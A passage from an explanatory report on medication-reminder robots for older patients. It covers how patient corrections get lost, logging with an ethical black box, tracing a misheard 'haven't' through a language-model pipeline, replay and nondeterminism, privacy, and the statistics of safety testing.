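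Her answer and the pillbox's record are probably connected, though. She may say yes because she remembers opening the box, even though the telephone then rang and she put the tablet down without taking it. The pillbox's record would support her mistaken answer, and so would a picture of the tablet in her hand.

It therefore makes sense to record what kind of evidence supports each entry and to mark the dose "unknown" when two kinds disagree. A doctor who sees "taken, on the patient's word" thirty times in a row beside a high blood-pressure reading may ask more questions before increasing the dose. Each additional sensor also means more monitoring, so a patient who only takes a daily vitamin has little reason to accept a camera.

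### How corrections go wrong

A robot can accept a correction and still fail to follow it later. In the simplest case, it loses the correction when it restarts. If a language model runs the conversation, an instruction such as "five o'clock from now on" may exist only in the text of that conversation, and the next one starts without it. Even a correction in permanent storage can be lost if the pharmacy's nightly update replaces the whole schedule and restores four o'clock. The robot should save the change, read it back from storage and only then tell the patient that the change has been made. It should also store preferences separately from the prescription, so that updating one doesn't overwrite the other.

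The robot may also apply a correction to the wrong medicine. If it has just announced two tablets, "that one" could mean either, and a program that always picks the last one mentioned will sometimes be wrong. Similar names, such as hydralazine and hydroxyzine, add to the risk. Showing a picture of the packet beside the new time can help the patient notice the mistake, provided the picture matches her packet. Pharmacies often switch between manufacturers, so the picture may need updating with each delivery.

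Some robots apply a single remark too broadly. A patient moves her cholesterol tablet to five o'clock, and the robot moves all her afternoon medicines to five, or it turns an exception for today's dentist appointment into a daily rule. The way a program stores preferences can cause this by itself. In the Tufts design, for example, a preference about activities applies to a type of medicine, so a comment about one tablet could change the time of several. The safest default is to apply each correction to one medicine on one day. If the patient makes the same correction three days in a row, the robot can ask whether to make it permanent.

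The robot may also take a correction from the wrong person. A visitor who says the patient has taken her medicine may be guessing, and the robot may mistake a voice on the television for an answer. Voice recognition seems a weak safeguard for dose changes, since illness and background noise can alter how a patient sounds. It is better to match the check to the risk. Anyone in the room may ask the robot to be quiet for ten minutes, because the reminder comes back. Changing the reminder time requires the patient's own confirmation or a chosen carer's account. Changing the dose requires the clinician's account, and the password should not be written on a note attached to the robot.

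This arrangement doesn't work when a family shares one account. Many participants in the Uppsala experiment blamed someone else's edit for the disputed time, and with a shared account nobody can check whether that is true. Each carer should have a separate account, and the patient should be able to see who has access and end it, for example when a home-care worker leaves the job. The chat app that Liang and colleagues built conveniently serves several carers at the same time, but their edits can conflict. If a son and a daughter change the same reminder within a minute of each other, the robot should show both of them the conflict instead of silently keeping the later change.

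Their system also lets a patient create a reminder by saying a medicine, a dose and a time in one sentence. Under the rules in the authority table, the robot could accept the time from her at once, but it would have to check the medicine and dose against the prescription, so that a misheard "two" doesn't lead it to remind her to take the wrong dose.

### When the patient can't get the correction across

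Sometimes a patient knows that the robot is wrong but can't correct it. When people misunderstand each other, they repeat themselves, rephrase, or ask what the other person meant, which linguists call conversational repair. Spagnolli and colleagues describe how a doctor may open a visit by asking about an old complaint, and the patient redirects the conversation with a phrase such as "This time, nothing to do with…". A patient can't make this kind of repair with a robot that accepts only an answer to its last question.

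Buttons help patients whose speech is hard to recognise, but they can also block a correction if none of the listed answers fits. Spagnolli and colleagues recommend that the options cover every valid reason for the conversation. In their example, the assistant in a headache app tells the patient that there are still a few things to do, but one of the answers it offers, "reporting a headache", doesn't fit that remark. If a medication robot offered only "taken" and "not taken", a patient whose doctor stopped the medicine yesterday would have no suitable answer. She would probably press whichever button ends the reminder, and the record would then show a dose she didn't take. A third button, "Something's wrong", could lead to a short list of problems and the option to call a carer.

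The wording of a question can also discourage corrections. In medical visits, "Is there anything else?" tends to suggest that the doctor expects a no, so Spagnolli and colleagues prefer a question such as "Are there other things that you wanted to address today?" A robot could ask "What else should I change?" after saving a new reminder time. Asking this after every dose would be tiresome, but once a week seems reasonable.

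A patient must also be able to hear what she is confirming. One carer in Ahmad and colleagues' workshops doubted that his mother, who wears two hearing aids, would understand a robot's voice. If she nods at a question she hasn't heard, she confirms any mistake in it. Showing the sentence in large letters and asking her to choose between "four o'clock" and "five o'clock" is safer than asking for a yes, because she can't choose a time by saying yes out of politeness or confusion.

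Little of the evidence for these methods comes from patients or carers correcting robots. Spagnolli and colleagues based their recommendations on research into conversations between patients and doctors, and illustrated them with a text-based app. The guests in the restaurant experiment were, on average, far younger than most people who need a reminder robot. Liang and colleagues state that people with cognitive impairments such as dementia can't use their system. None of these studies measured how often older patients, with or without dementia, succeed in correcting a robot.

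Several steps of the procedure may not work for a patient with dementia. She may forget the restated sentence before she can confirm it, or confirm a five o'clock reminder and be surprised by it the same afternoon. An undo button won't help her much if she doesn't remember the change. The robot could accept her requests when they only delay a reminder within the prescription's limits, and send any lasting change to a carer for confirmation. The carer can also do much of the repair in person, as the people around Ida did in the workshops.

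Patients who fail to correct a robot can still switch it off. One carer had bought an Amazon Alexa partly to remind his parents to take their medicines, but his father kept turning it off because he thought it used too much electricity. A medication robot has to be designed to handle this. When someone switches it back on, it should mark the doses that were due while it was off as "unknown" and ask about them before it gives the next reminder.

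## Recording and diagnosing a failure

Correcting a false entry in the intake record doesn't remove its cause, so the robot may make the same mistake the next evening. Someone has to find the component, or the person's change, that caused the failure. Engineers call this fault localisation. The Worcester Polytechnic Institute team behind the Pepper medication system in *Assist-As-Needed* couldn't localise even a fault as simple as a slow reply.

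### The Pepper medication system

The system is meant for people with dementia and, like the Tufts sorting robot, increases its help only as needed. It starts with a spoken reminder, then adds gestures, and finally leads the patient to her medicine and talks her through taking it. The researchers map the rooms beforehand and mark where she might have left the bottle. The robot drives to these places in turn and looks for the bottle with its head camera and an object-detection program, YOLOv11. When the robot finds the bottle, it points to it and asks the patient to press a button on the robot's screen and speak. Whisper transcribes her words, and GPT-4o interprets them and writes the next instruction.

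Twelve healthy adults tested the robot in a university laboratory. Each had to find an emptied pill bottle in a cluttered room and open the cap. In the first round, the robot stood by and gave spoken hints only on request. The researchers then moved the bottle and the objects around it, and after a 15-minute break the robot gave full guidance. Participants took 91.8 seconds to spot the bottle with spoken hints and 29.7 seconds with full guidance.

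All participants did the round with full guidance second, when they already knew the room, the bottle and the robot, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The robot also had a map of likely places, which would help less in a home where the bottle might be somewhere unexpected. The number of spoken exchanges rose from 3 to 5.5. The team sees this as a sign of engagement, but more exchanges also give the robot more chances to mishear.

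Participants complained of slow responses. The cause could have been Whisper, GPT-4o, the object detector, the route planner or the Wi-Fi link between the robot's two computers. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they hadn't built timing measurements into the whole chain. They plan to add them. In an invented example, the measurements might look like this:

| Event | Time | Since the previous event |
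|---|---|---|
| Patient stops speaking | 8:00:04.0 | |
| Second computer receives the recording | 8:00:04.6 | 0.6 s |
| Whisper finishes the transcript | 8:00:06.1 | 1.5 s |
| GPT-4o's reply arrives | 8:00:11.3 | 5.2 s |
| Robot starts speaking | 8:00:11.7 | 0.4 s |

The patient waits 7.7 seconds, of which GPT-4o takes 5.2. A faster speech recogniser would save at most 1.5 seconds. This breakdown is accurate only if the computers' clocks agree. If the second computer's clock were a second slow, the recording would seem to arrive before the patient had stopped speaking.

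A false entry is harder to trace than a delay, because the patient notices a delay at once. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a traditional program raises an error where it fails, but a system run by a language model can fail silently and only later produce a wrong or unsafe result. An investigator therefore needs to know what each component received and produced, and when.

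### The ethical black box

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can work out what caused a failure. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) propose an equivalent for robots and publish a first draft of an open standard for it. They call the recorder "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to use social robots without one. If other developers adopted the draft, it could supply the common log format that the higher investigator levels of IEEE 7001 require.

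Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does, and the robot can't read the recorder. Winfield and colleagues suggest using the stored data to answer a patient who asks "Why did you just do that?", but they note that this would break the one-way rule. A medication robot could instead keep two copies of its event log, the time-stamped record of its inputs, intermediate results, decisions and outputs. It would draw its explanations from a working copy and send a second copy to the recorder. If somebody later altered the working copy, an investigator could find the change by comparing the two.

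The recorder holds three types of record. A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it. A single "data data" record lists how many records the recorder holds and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the others are "robot data" records, which describe what happened. These are the most useful fields for a medication robot:

| Field | Content | Example |
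|---|---|---|
| `micI` | Sound from a microphone | The patient's answer |
| `txtC` | Text of a typed or spoken command | "I'll have it after breakfast" |
| `decC` | Code for the robot's decision, with an optional reason | 0012, patient asked to wait |
| `txtR` | Text of the robot's reply | "All right, I'll remind you again at nine" |
| `botT` | Time on the robot's own clock | 08:00:11 |

The draft makes all of these fields optional except the robot's time, so a recorder could comply without storing any sentences or decisions. A hospital that buys a robot should therefore specify the fields it needs. The draft also gives each record a checksum, a short code computed from the contents, which reveals accidental damage. But the checksum is non-cryptographic, so a person who altered a record could easily compute a new one to match. A digital signature would offer better protection if the manufacturer's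 conduct is in question.

When the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest records, which could include the exchanges that matter. The draft suggests recording movements and nearby obstacles every two seconds and a camera image every ten, or 51,840 records a day. At that rate, a recorder with room for 100,000 records would lose Monday morning's conversation by Wednesday morning. A daughter who refills the pill box on Sundays would find the leftover tablet after that record was gone. Separate storage of the same size for medication exchanges would take about nine years to fill at 30 records a day.

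### What a robot with a language model should record

The draft has one field for the text that goes into the robot and one for the text that comes out. That's too little for a robot with a language model, because the answer also depends on instructions, earlier conversation and settings that the patient never sees. A more complete log would contain the following:

| Log entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
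|---|---|
| Raw audio, with start and end times | Whether the microphone captured the whole answer |
| Original transcript, with alternatives and their confidence | Whether the recogniser misheard, and whether the right words came a close second |
| Full prompt, including instructions, earlier conversation and the list of medicines | Which tablets "the evening one" could refer to |
| Text retrieved from a leaflet or database | Whether a false statement came from the source or the model |
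| Exact model version and settings | Whether anyone can run the same model again |
| Model's output before any program edits it | Whether the model or a later step introduced the error |
| Rule that the decision core applied, and the data it used | Whether the rule or its input was wrong |
| Every edit to the schedule or intake record, with its author, time, old value and new value | Whether a person or another program changed the entry |
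| Reply, and whether the robot finished speaking it | What the patient could have heard |

Storage is unlikely to be a problem. Ten seconds of uncompressed audio, at a quality good enough for speech recognition, takes up about 320 kilobytes. Thirty recordings a day add up to roughly 3.5 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card.

If a system saves only its outputs, developers can't reliably diagnose many of its failures. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined an older collection of 184 failures in systems built from several language-model components. The logs recorded each component's outputs but not its inputs. In at least 21 per cent of the cases, developers couldn't reliably identify the cause.

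### A missed evening dose

Suppose a robot asks a patient at 8 p.m. whether she has taken her tablets, and she answers, "I haven't taken the evening one." The robot records the evening dose as taken and cancels the 8:30 reminder. The next morning, her daughter finds the tablet still in its compartment.

The intake record contains only the word "taken" and a time, which fits many explanations. The full log can separate them:

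| Possible cause | Log entries that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The microphone missed the start of her answer | The recording begins with "taken the evening one" |
| The recogniser misheard her | The recording has "haven't", and the transcript has "have" |
| A program tidied the transcript wrongly | The original transcript has "haven't", and the edited one has "have" |
| The prompt lacked something the model needed | The transcript is right, but the prompt lists only her morning tablet |
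| The language model misread her answer | The transcript and prompt are right, but the model's message is "taken" |
| The decision core applied a wrong rule | The message is "not taken", but the core enters "taken" |
| A person or another program changed the entry | The entry was "not taken" at 8.00, and her son's account changed it at 8.10 |

The investigator starts with the recording and checks each later step until the meaning changes. Here she clearly hears "haven't", but the transcript reads "I have taken the evening one", with a confidence of 0.58. The correct sentence ranks second, with 0.39. Every later step is consistent with the wrong transcript, so the error began in the recogniser.

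But it may be better to fix a later step than the recogniser. The two sentences had similar scores, so the robot could have asked again. In any case, it should have read the report back to her before entering it, and the log contains no read-back. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a later component if that component was supposed to catch the error and did not. By this rule, the missing read-back caused the failure. That seems the more useful answer, because recognisers will continue to mishear some patients, while the manufacturer can probably repair the read-back step within days. The rule works only if the specification makes a component responsible for the check.

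The investigator also has to establish whether the false entry caused the patient to miss her dose. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) recommend why-because analysis. Investigators draw a diagram of the events that led to an accident, including things that should have happened but didn't. They then test each link by asking whether the later event would still have occurred without the earlier one.

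Without the false entry, the robot would have reminded the patient at half past eight. If she usually takes her tablet after a second reminder, the false entry probably caused the missed dose. If she switched the robot off at a quarter past eight, the reminder would not have reached her anyway, and the entry made no difference that evening. The manufacturer still has to fix the fault in that case, but the family also needs to know why she switched the robot off. Answering such questions requires a log that includes cancelled reminders, because a reminder that never plays leaves no other trace.

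### Replaying the exchange

The investigator can test her conclusion by running the saved inputs through the robot's software again and replacing one component's output at a time. She has to use a copy of the schedule and intake record, so that the test doesn't change what the robot tells the patient tonight. The results might look like this:

| What she replaces | New entry | What follows |
|---|---|---|
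| Nothing | Taken | The failure is repeatable |
| The transcript, with the patient's actual words | Not taken | The later components handle the right words correctly |
| The recogniser, with a newer version | Not taken | The recording was clear enough, and an update might help |
| The language model, with a different one that receives the wrong transcript | Taken | Changing the language model alone wouldn't have helped |

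If the correct transcript had still produced "taken", she would next have replaced the language model's message with "not taken" and watched what the decision core did. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a debugging method that automates this kind of test. It generates a hypothesis about the cause, changes an intermediate state and checks whether the failure disappears.

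If a change removes the failure in a replay, this shows only that the change would have prevented it. A newer recogniser and a read-back question might each have prevented the medication error, so a replay can produce several remedies without identifying a single cause. The manufacturer then has to choose among them and may sensibly adopt more than one.

### Why a replay can fail

The same sentence may produce "not taken" today although it produced "taken" last night, because most language models choose each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely piece. If the temperature was above zero, the investigator has to repeat the run many times. If the model misreads a correct transcript once in 20 attempts, ten replays would all come out right about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). She would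 need 59 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once.

Setting a model's temperature to zero makes its output more repeatable, but doesn't guarantee the same text every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a model may produce different text for the same prompt depending on whether a server processes it alone or in a batch with other customers' requests. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers change the order of such sums to suit the size of the batch. If two pieces of text are almost equally likely, the difference in rounding can determine which one the model produces.

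Replay is therefore least dependable in borderline cases, such as an answer that the model could just as easily have classed as "taken" or "not taken". *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch of requests. But a customer's request is processed in a different batch each time, and the robot's manufacturer can't normally record which other requests were in it.

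Some of the other conditions are easier to record. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. It offers a seed, a starting number for the random choices, and a system fingerprint, a code that helps customers track changes on OpenAI's side. If the manufacturer runs the model itself, it should also log the type and number of graphics processors, the batch size and the numerical precision. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), all of these can affect whether a result is reproducible.

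A language model can be made to repeat its outputs exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects their results. The model Qwen3-8B then gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, but the system's processing capacity fell by about 61.5 per cent. That loss is a serious drawback for a company with millions of users, but a robot that interprets a few dozen sentences a day on its own computer could easily tolerate it.

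The model may also have changed since the failure. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine companies that sell access to their own models disclose about changes to those models. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, but only five document a name that customers can tie to a fixed version. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach is the one used in the published safety tests. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. If the log recorded only that name, an investigator couldn't tell which release had misread the patient.

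Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in language models served through APIs. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probability each model assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, the model behind a robot that used one service for three years would change two or three times.

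Providers differed greatly, which the average doesn't show. The researchers detected no change in any of OpenAI's 19 services, including a dated version of GPT-4o, but detected one in the GPT-4o that Microsoft's Azure provides. Their method can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, and they had no confirmed list of changes to compare their results with. Two of the providers they asked, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details. For a medication robot, the safest option would be to use an open model and archive the exact file. Otherwise, the manufacturer should at least log a dated version.

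An incomplete record of the prompt can also make a replay misleading. If the log contains the patient's last sentence but not the list of medicines, the investigator has to guess what information the model had about "the evening one". The reconstructed prompt may then produce the right answer only because it includes a line that was missing from the original that night.

### Automatic fault-finding

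A hospital with forty robots would like software to read the logs and point out the faulty step. Current tools can narrow the search, but they're wrong too often to replace an investigator.

Chen and colleagues collected 220 complete logs of failed tasks, such as answering research questions and repairing software, and had experts mark the responsible component and the decisive step. They then gave the logs to a program in which a language model could search for the information it needed:

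| Information available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Log without the components' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Complete log and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Missing inputs reduced the program's accuracy far more than the ability to rerun the system improved it. A manufacturer with limited money should therefore complete its logs before it builds an elaborate replay system. The experts did not fully agree either. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their first judgements scored 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step.

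Newer models do somewhat better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on the older collection of logs that contain only outputs. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on short logs (nine steps on average), with 52 per cent, and Opus 4.8 scored highest on long logs (29 steps on average), with 39 per cent. These scores are far above chance, but an engineer who relied on these models would start at the wrong step in about half of the short cases and three-fifths of the long ones. The percentages for long logs are consistent with a test set of only 28, in which case a single log would move a score by 3.6 points.

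Zheng and colleagues also examined the internal values of seven small open models as they read the logs. They trained a probe, a simple formula that uses these values to estimate whether a step caused the failure. With Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 48 per cent of short logs and 29 per cent of long ones. When asked directly, the model found it in at most 14 and 7 per cent respectively, so its internal values evidently contained information that its answers didn't. The researchers then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the failing step and the parts that write the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's score on short logs to 30 per cent.

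This is an achievement for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but it has limited use for a medication robot. The probe examines a model that reviews the log, not the model that made the mistake, so it can't explain why a language model turned "haven't" into "taken". It also needs access to the model's internal values, which suppliers of commercial models generally don't provide. The best commercial models still scored higher than the probe when the researchers just asked them.

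Checks against written rules can find some faults with far more certainty. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes a tool called AgentRx, in which a language model lists conditions that a correct run should meet. The tool checks every step against them and passes the results to a second model for judgement. In a medication robot, engineers could write most of these conditions by hand, and a program would find every violation in the log. One condition might be that the robot logs a dose as "taken" only after a "taken" message about that dose.

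Such a program would still miss the misheard "haven't", because every step after the recogniser followed its rules. A person would notice it by listening to three seconds of audio. *Diagnosing Robotics Systems Issues with Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar limit in tests on real support requests at a robotics company. The language models matched the company's experts in some cases but couldn't fully replace their analysis.

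### Mock accident investigations

Investigators need practice with real logs and real witnesses. RoboTIPS, a British research project, stages accidents with volunteers so that investigators can get this practice without waiting for patients to be harmed. The investigators don't know the script.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024) describes an accident from this series that Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged in February 2024. A warehouse worker, "Paul", wore a powered frame that helped him lift boxes. He scuffled with his supervisor, who fell. Paul ignored advice to take a break and carried on alone, and a box fell on his face when the frame stopped responding. Two investigators then interviewed everyone involved and examined the data from an ethical black box, which had stored 12 measurements every second.

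The investigators were highly confident about what had caused Paul's accident. Every measurement dropped to zero when it happened, so they concluded that the frame had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had disconnected it. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The data showed no arm movement at that moment, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed his supervisor, but an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from capturing his muscle signals.

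The investigators had trouble understanding the raw data and wanted a tool to plot it or play it back. They also realised that a row of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had stopped working, so they recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. A medication robot needs a heartbeat too. Without one, an evening with no entries could mean that nobody spoke, that the robot was off or that the recorder had failed.

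In hindsight, the investigators would have looked at the data before the interviews to help them ask better questions. But they saw a risk in that order, since a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete. In the case of the missed dose, an investigator who has already read "I have taken the evening one" might treat the patient's denial as a lapse of memory, when she should listen to the recording first.

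The exoskeleton exercise doesn't test whether investigators can trace an error through a speech recogniser and a language model. A fictional case in *Robot Accident Investigation* is closer to home care. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her robot fails to raise the alarm. Its log shows that it repeatedly lost connection to her smart home and asked aloud for help several times. Rose probably didn't understand these requests. The investigators learn from a cleaner that Rose regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which the log couldn't have shown. The disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors.

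Winfield and colleagues wrote the case as an illustration, so it isn't evidence that the method works. It leads to a sensible recommendation to send connection faults to a maintenance engineer instead of announcing them to Rose. It also raises the question of who should investigate. A family may depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill, and the manufacturer may have neither the tools nor much desire to find its own mistake.

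### Logs and the patient's privacy

A log detailed enough to explain a missed dose also contains the patient's voice and the names of her medicines, and may include private conversations in the background. The *Assist-As-Needed* team protected its participants by deleting the robot's audio recordings immediately after each interaction, though a separate camera filmed the test sessions. With the audio deleted and no such camera in a patient's home, an investigator could not tell whether the speech recogniser had misheard the patient or she had said the wrong thing.

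The team plans to store descriptions of events instead of raw video and to let users configure how long the system keeps data. An entry such as "bottle opened" reveals much less than a film of the patient in her nightdress. But if the vision program mistakes a hand near the bottle for an opened cap, only the picture could expose the error. The same applies to a transcript without its recording. It makes sense to keep raw data for a short time and the events for longer:

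| Part of the log | How long to keep it | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and pictures | Two weeks | An investigator, with the patient's agreement |
| Transcripts, prompts and model outputs | Six months | An investigator, with the patient's agreement |
| Intake entries, decisions and edits | While the patient uses the robot | The patient, her clinician and carers she chooses |
| Timings, versions and fault codes | The life of the robot | The manufacturer |

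Keeping the robot's recordings for two weeks would allow time for somebody to find a leftover tablet when refilling a weekly pill box, and a few more days to report it. Pressing the "Something's wrong" button should stop the robot from deleting the recordings around that dose until the investigation ends. Manufacturers of high-risk systems should check whether the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs also applies to the audio.

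The rest of the log can still harm the patient after the audio is deleted. A full prompt may list every medicine the patient takes, and if the language model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier receives that list. *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations* (2024) warns that combining conversations with a robot's sound and pictures creates risks of surveillance, manipulation and commercial pressure. For instance, a company could learn from the log that a patient is lonely in the evenings and show them advertisements then. The purchase contract should forbid any use of the log beyond care, repair and investigation.

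Pepper records only after the patient presses a button, which helps keep her husband's conversation private, but participants found the buttons confusing. The team is considering recording when someone approaches or speaks. This would be easier for a person with dementia but would capture more of what other people say. A clear recording light and a short recording window after each question seem a fair compromise.

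People also have to trust that the log won't be used against them. *Robot Accident Investigation* explains that aviation and other safety-critical industries usually keep accident investigations separate from discipline and legal blame, so that staff will speak openly. A home-care worker who changed an entry by mistake may hide it if her employer searches the log for reasons to dismiss her. The investigator should know who made each edit, but can usually describe the mistake to the employer without naming the worker.

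Privacy also limits what manufacturers can learn from each other. The company in *Diagnosing Robotics Systems Issues with Large Language Models* removed personal details from its support requests for internal use, but didn't publish them because they might still reveal sensitive information about products and customers. After a missed dose, a manufacturer could share a short description of the cause and the remedy without the patient's words. Another company could then test its robot for the same confusion between "haven't" and "have" before a patient misses a dose.

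## Testing before and during clinical use

Besides checking a robot for known mistakes, the manufacturer has to decide what else to test, in what order, and which results should keep the robot away from patients.

It makes sense to begin with tests that can't hurt anyone and involve patients only after the robot passes them. In this table, a harmful error is one that would cause a missed, double or wrong dose if nobody stepped in.

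| Stage | What testers measure | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Each part's errors on realistic input, by patient group | Reversed or invented reports of a dose are too frequent for later checks to handle |
| Whole chain | Whether the intake record, schedule and reply match what the speaker said | A harmful error, or a log that doesn't reveal where an error began |
| Injected faults | How many planted faults the robot catches, and what it does next | One fault that makes the robot recommend a second dose or change a constraint |
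| Simulated patients | Errors, and attempts to correct them, in full conversations | The robot accepts an unauthorised dose change or loses a valid correction |
| Supervised pilot | The robot's record compared with a nurse's own notes | A harmful error that only the nurse caught |
| Monitored use | The robot's record compared with pill counts, plus incidents and alerts | A harmful error, an untested update, or nobody available to respond to alerts |

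Component tests should use realistic input, so the interpretation step should be tested on transcripts of real patients that keep the speech recogniser's mistakes. A low word error rate isn't enough for the recogniser to pass, because it can still drop a "not" and reverse the patient's meaning.

To test the whole chain, testers can play recordings of patients through a loudspeaker in a furnished room with the television on, then read the intake record. If the patient said "haven't" and the record contains "taken", the robot has failed, even if every component passed its own test. Testers should also time each step, which the Worcester team couldn't do with its Pepper robot.

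Testers cause some failures on purpose because they are too rare to wait for. They can change "haven't" to "have" in the transcript, cut the Wi-Fi mid-sentence, cover the camera, or run the pharmacy's nightly update just after a patient moves a reminder. A safe robot responds by asking again, marking the dose "unknown", or calling a carer.

A simulated patient can be a trained actor or a computer program. An actor can slur a word, answer the wrong question or insist that the doctor has doubled the dose. A language model that plays the patient can hold thousands of written conversations overnight, but these don't test the microphone or the speech recogniser, and the model's messages are probably clearer than what many patients would say. If the robot uses the same model, both may also misinterpret the same things. Programs are therefore most useful for finding awkward conversations that actors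 can repeat aloud.

In a supervised pilot, real patients use the robot while a nurse remains responsible for every dose. The nurse should write down what the patient took before seeing the robot's record, so that it can't influence her. Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, used a method that would suit such a pilot. They filmed 28 patients at a geriatric day hospital in Paris talking to ARI, the humanoid from the restaurant experiment, and checked each of the 130 exchanges for comprehension failures, inappropriate answers, unfinished answers and technical errors. A medication pilot could also check for false intake entries.

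A pilot should also include everyone who starts in its results. The Paris team recruited 41 people but excluded 13 from the analysis, for reasons including refusal to engage with the robot and technical malfunctions during the session. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of conversations, but a safety test should report malfunctions as results.

Once the robot works without a nurse beside it, the weekly refill of the pill box provides a simple check on its records. If the record shows seven doses taken and two tablets are left, at least two entries are probably wrong. Staff can also watch for sudden changes in how often doses are marked "unknown". Suppose forty robots in a hospital handle 400 medication exchanges a day, and 1 per cent of these, or four a day, normally end that way. If the cases are independent, ten or more would occur by chance on fewer than one day in a hundred, so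 staff should then look for a cause, such as a change in the supplier's recogniser.

### How many clean trials are enough

If a robot completes 300 independent test exchanges without a harmful error, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 1 per cent. With a true error rate of p, the probability of 300 error-free exchanges is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. For n error-free exchanges, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

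| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Harmful errors still possible at 400 exchanges a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Four a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Two in five days |
| 438,000 | 0.0007% | One a year |

The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the trials alone can't establish that. No hospital will run 438,000 test exchanges before it buys a robot. This is another reason to put dose limits into written rules and to concentrate the trials on the parts that nobody can inspect.

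If one harmful error occurs, testers need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to show that the rate of such errors is below 0.1 per cent. They also must not repeat a failed test until the robot passes by chance. A robot with a true error rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a harmful error, but if the manufacturer makes a trivial change after each failure and tests again, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40 per cent.

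The calculation also assumes that the exchanges are independent, but exchanges with the same patient usually aren't. In the second part of the Paris study, 94 exchanges came from 18 people. A common correction divides the number of exchanges by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per patient and ρ measures how similar one patient's exchanges are, from 0 (no more similar than exchanges with different patients) to 1 (identical). With 30 exchanges from each of ten patients and ρ = 0.1, the 300 exchanges are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 to 3.9 per cent. Testing 300 patients once is therefore better than testing ten patients thirty times, although repeated testing can reveal problems that develop over time.

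A good overall result can hide a weak one for a particular group. If 3,000 trials are completed without a failure and people with dysarthria contribute 300 of them, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent for all patients but 1 per cent for people with dysarthria.

Planting faults can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the speech recogniser reverses the meaning of 2 per cent of reports, and the robot reads each report back to the patient. Testers plant 300 reversals, and all of them are caught during the read-back. At most about 1 per cent of reversals could go uncaught, which is 0.02 per cent of all reports (0.02 × 0.01). Ordinary testing would need about 15,000 error-free trials to show the same. But this method depends on the 2 per cent estimate being accurate, and on testers being as likely as real patients to say yes to a sentence they haven't quite heard.

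### Measuring correctability

Error rates don't reveal whether people can put an error right. To find out, testers can let the robot make wrong statements or entries during a session with sweets in place of tablets, and follow what happens to each one. In an invented example, the results might look like this:

| What happens | Out of 100 planted errors | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| The patient notices | 60 | 60% |
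| She tries to correct the robot | 54 | 90% |
| The correction takes effect | 45 | 83% |
| It's still in place a week later | 40 | 89% |

A manufacturer could truthfully claim that 83 per cent of corrections take effect, even though 60 of the 100 errors remained or returned. The week before the final check should include a restart and a pharmacy update, because either can erase a correction.

Participants can notice an error without complaining about it. When ARI failed to answer, one Paris patient pointed out that the transcript on the screen was right, so the fault had to lie elsewhere. Others suspected their own hearing, their mask or a voice that was too quiet. Testers should therefore ask participants afterwards what seemed wrong. They should also count how often participants objected when the robot was right, because a patient who distrusts every reminder would notice all the planted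 errors but might miss many doses.

A robot may also accept corrections it should refuse. To test for this, testers can have a visitor report a dose that the patient didn't take, play a television scene in which someone says "I've had it", or ask for a double dose in the doctor's name. They count how many of these changes the robot accepts. A robot that refuses every correction would score perfectly, so manufacturers should publish this result beside the share of valid corrections that took effect. No unauthorised dose change is acceptable, and the 3/n rule again limits how much can be concluded from a test in which the robot accepts none.

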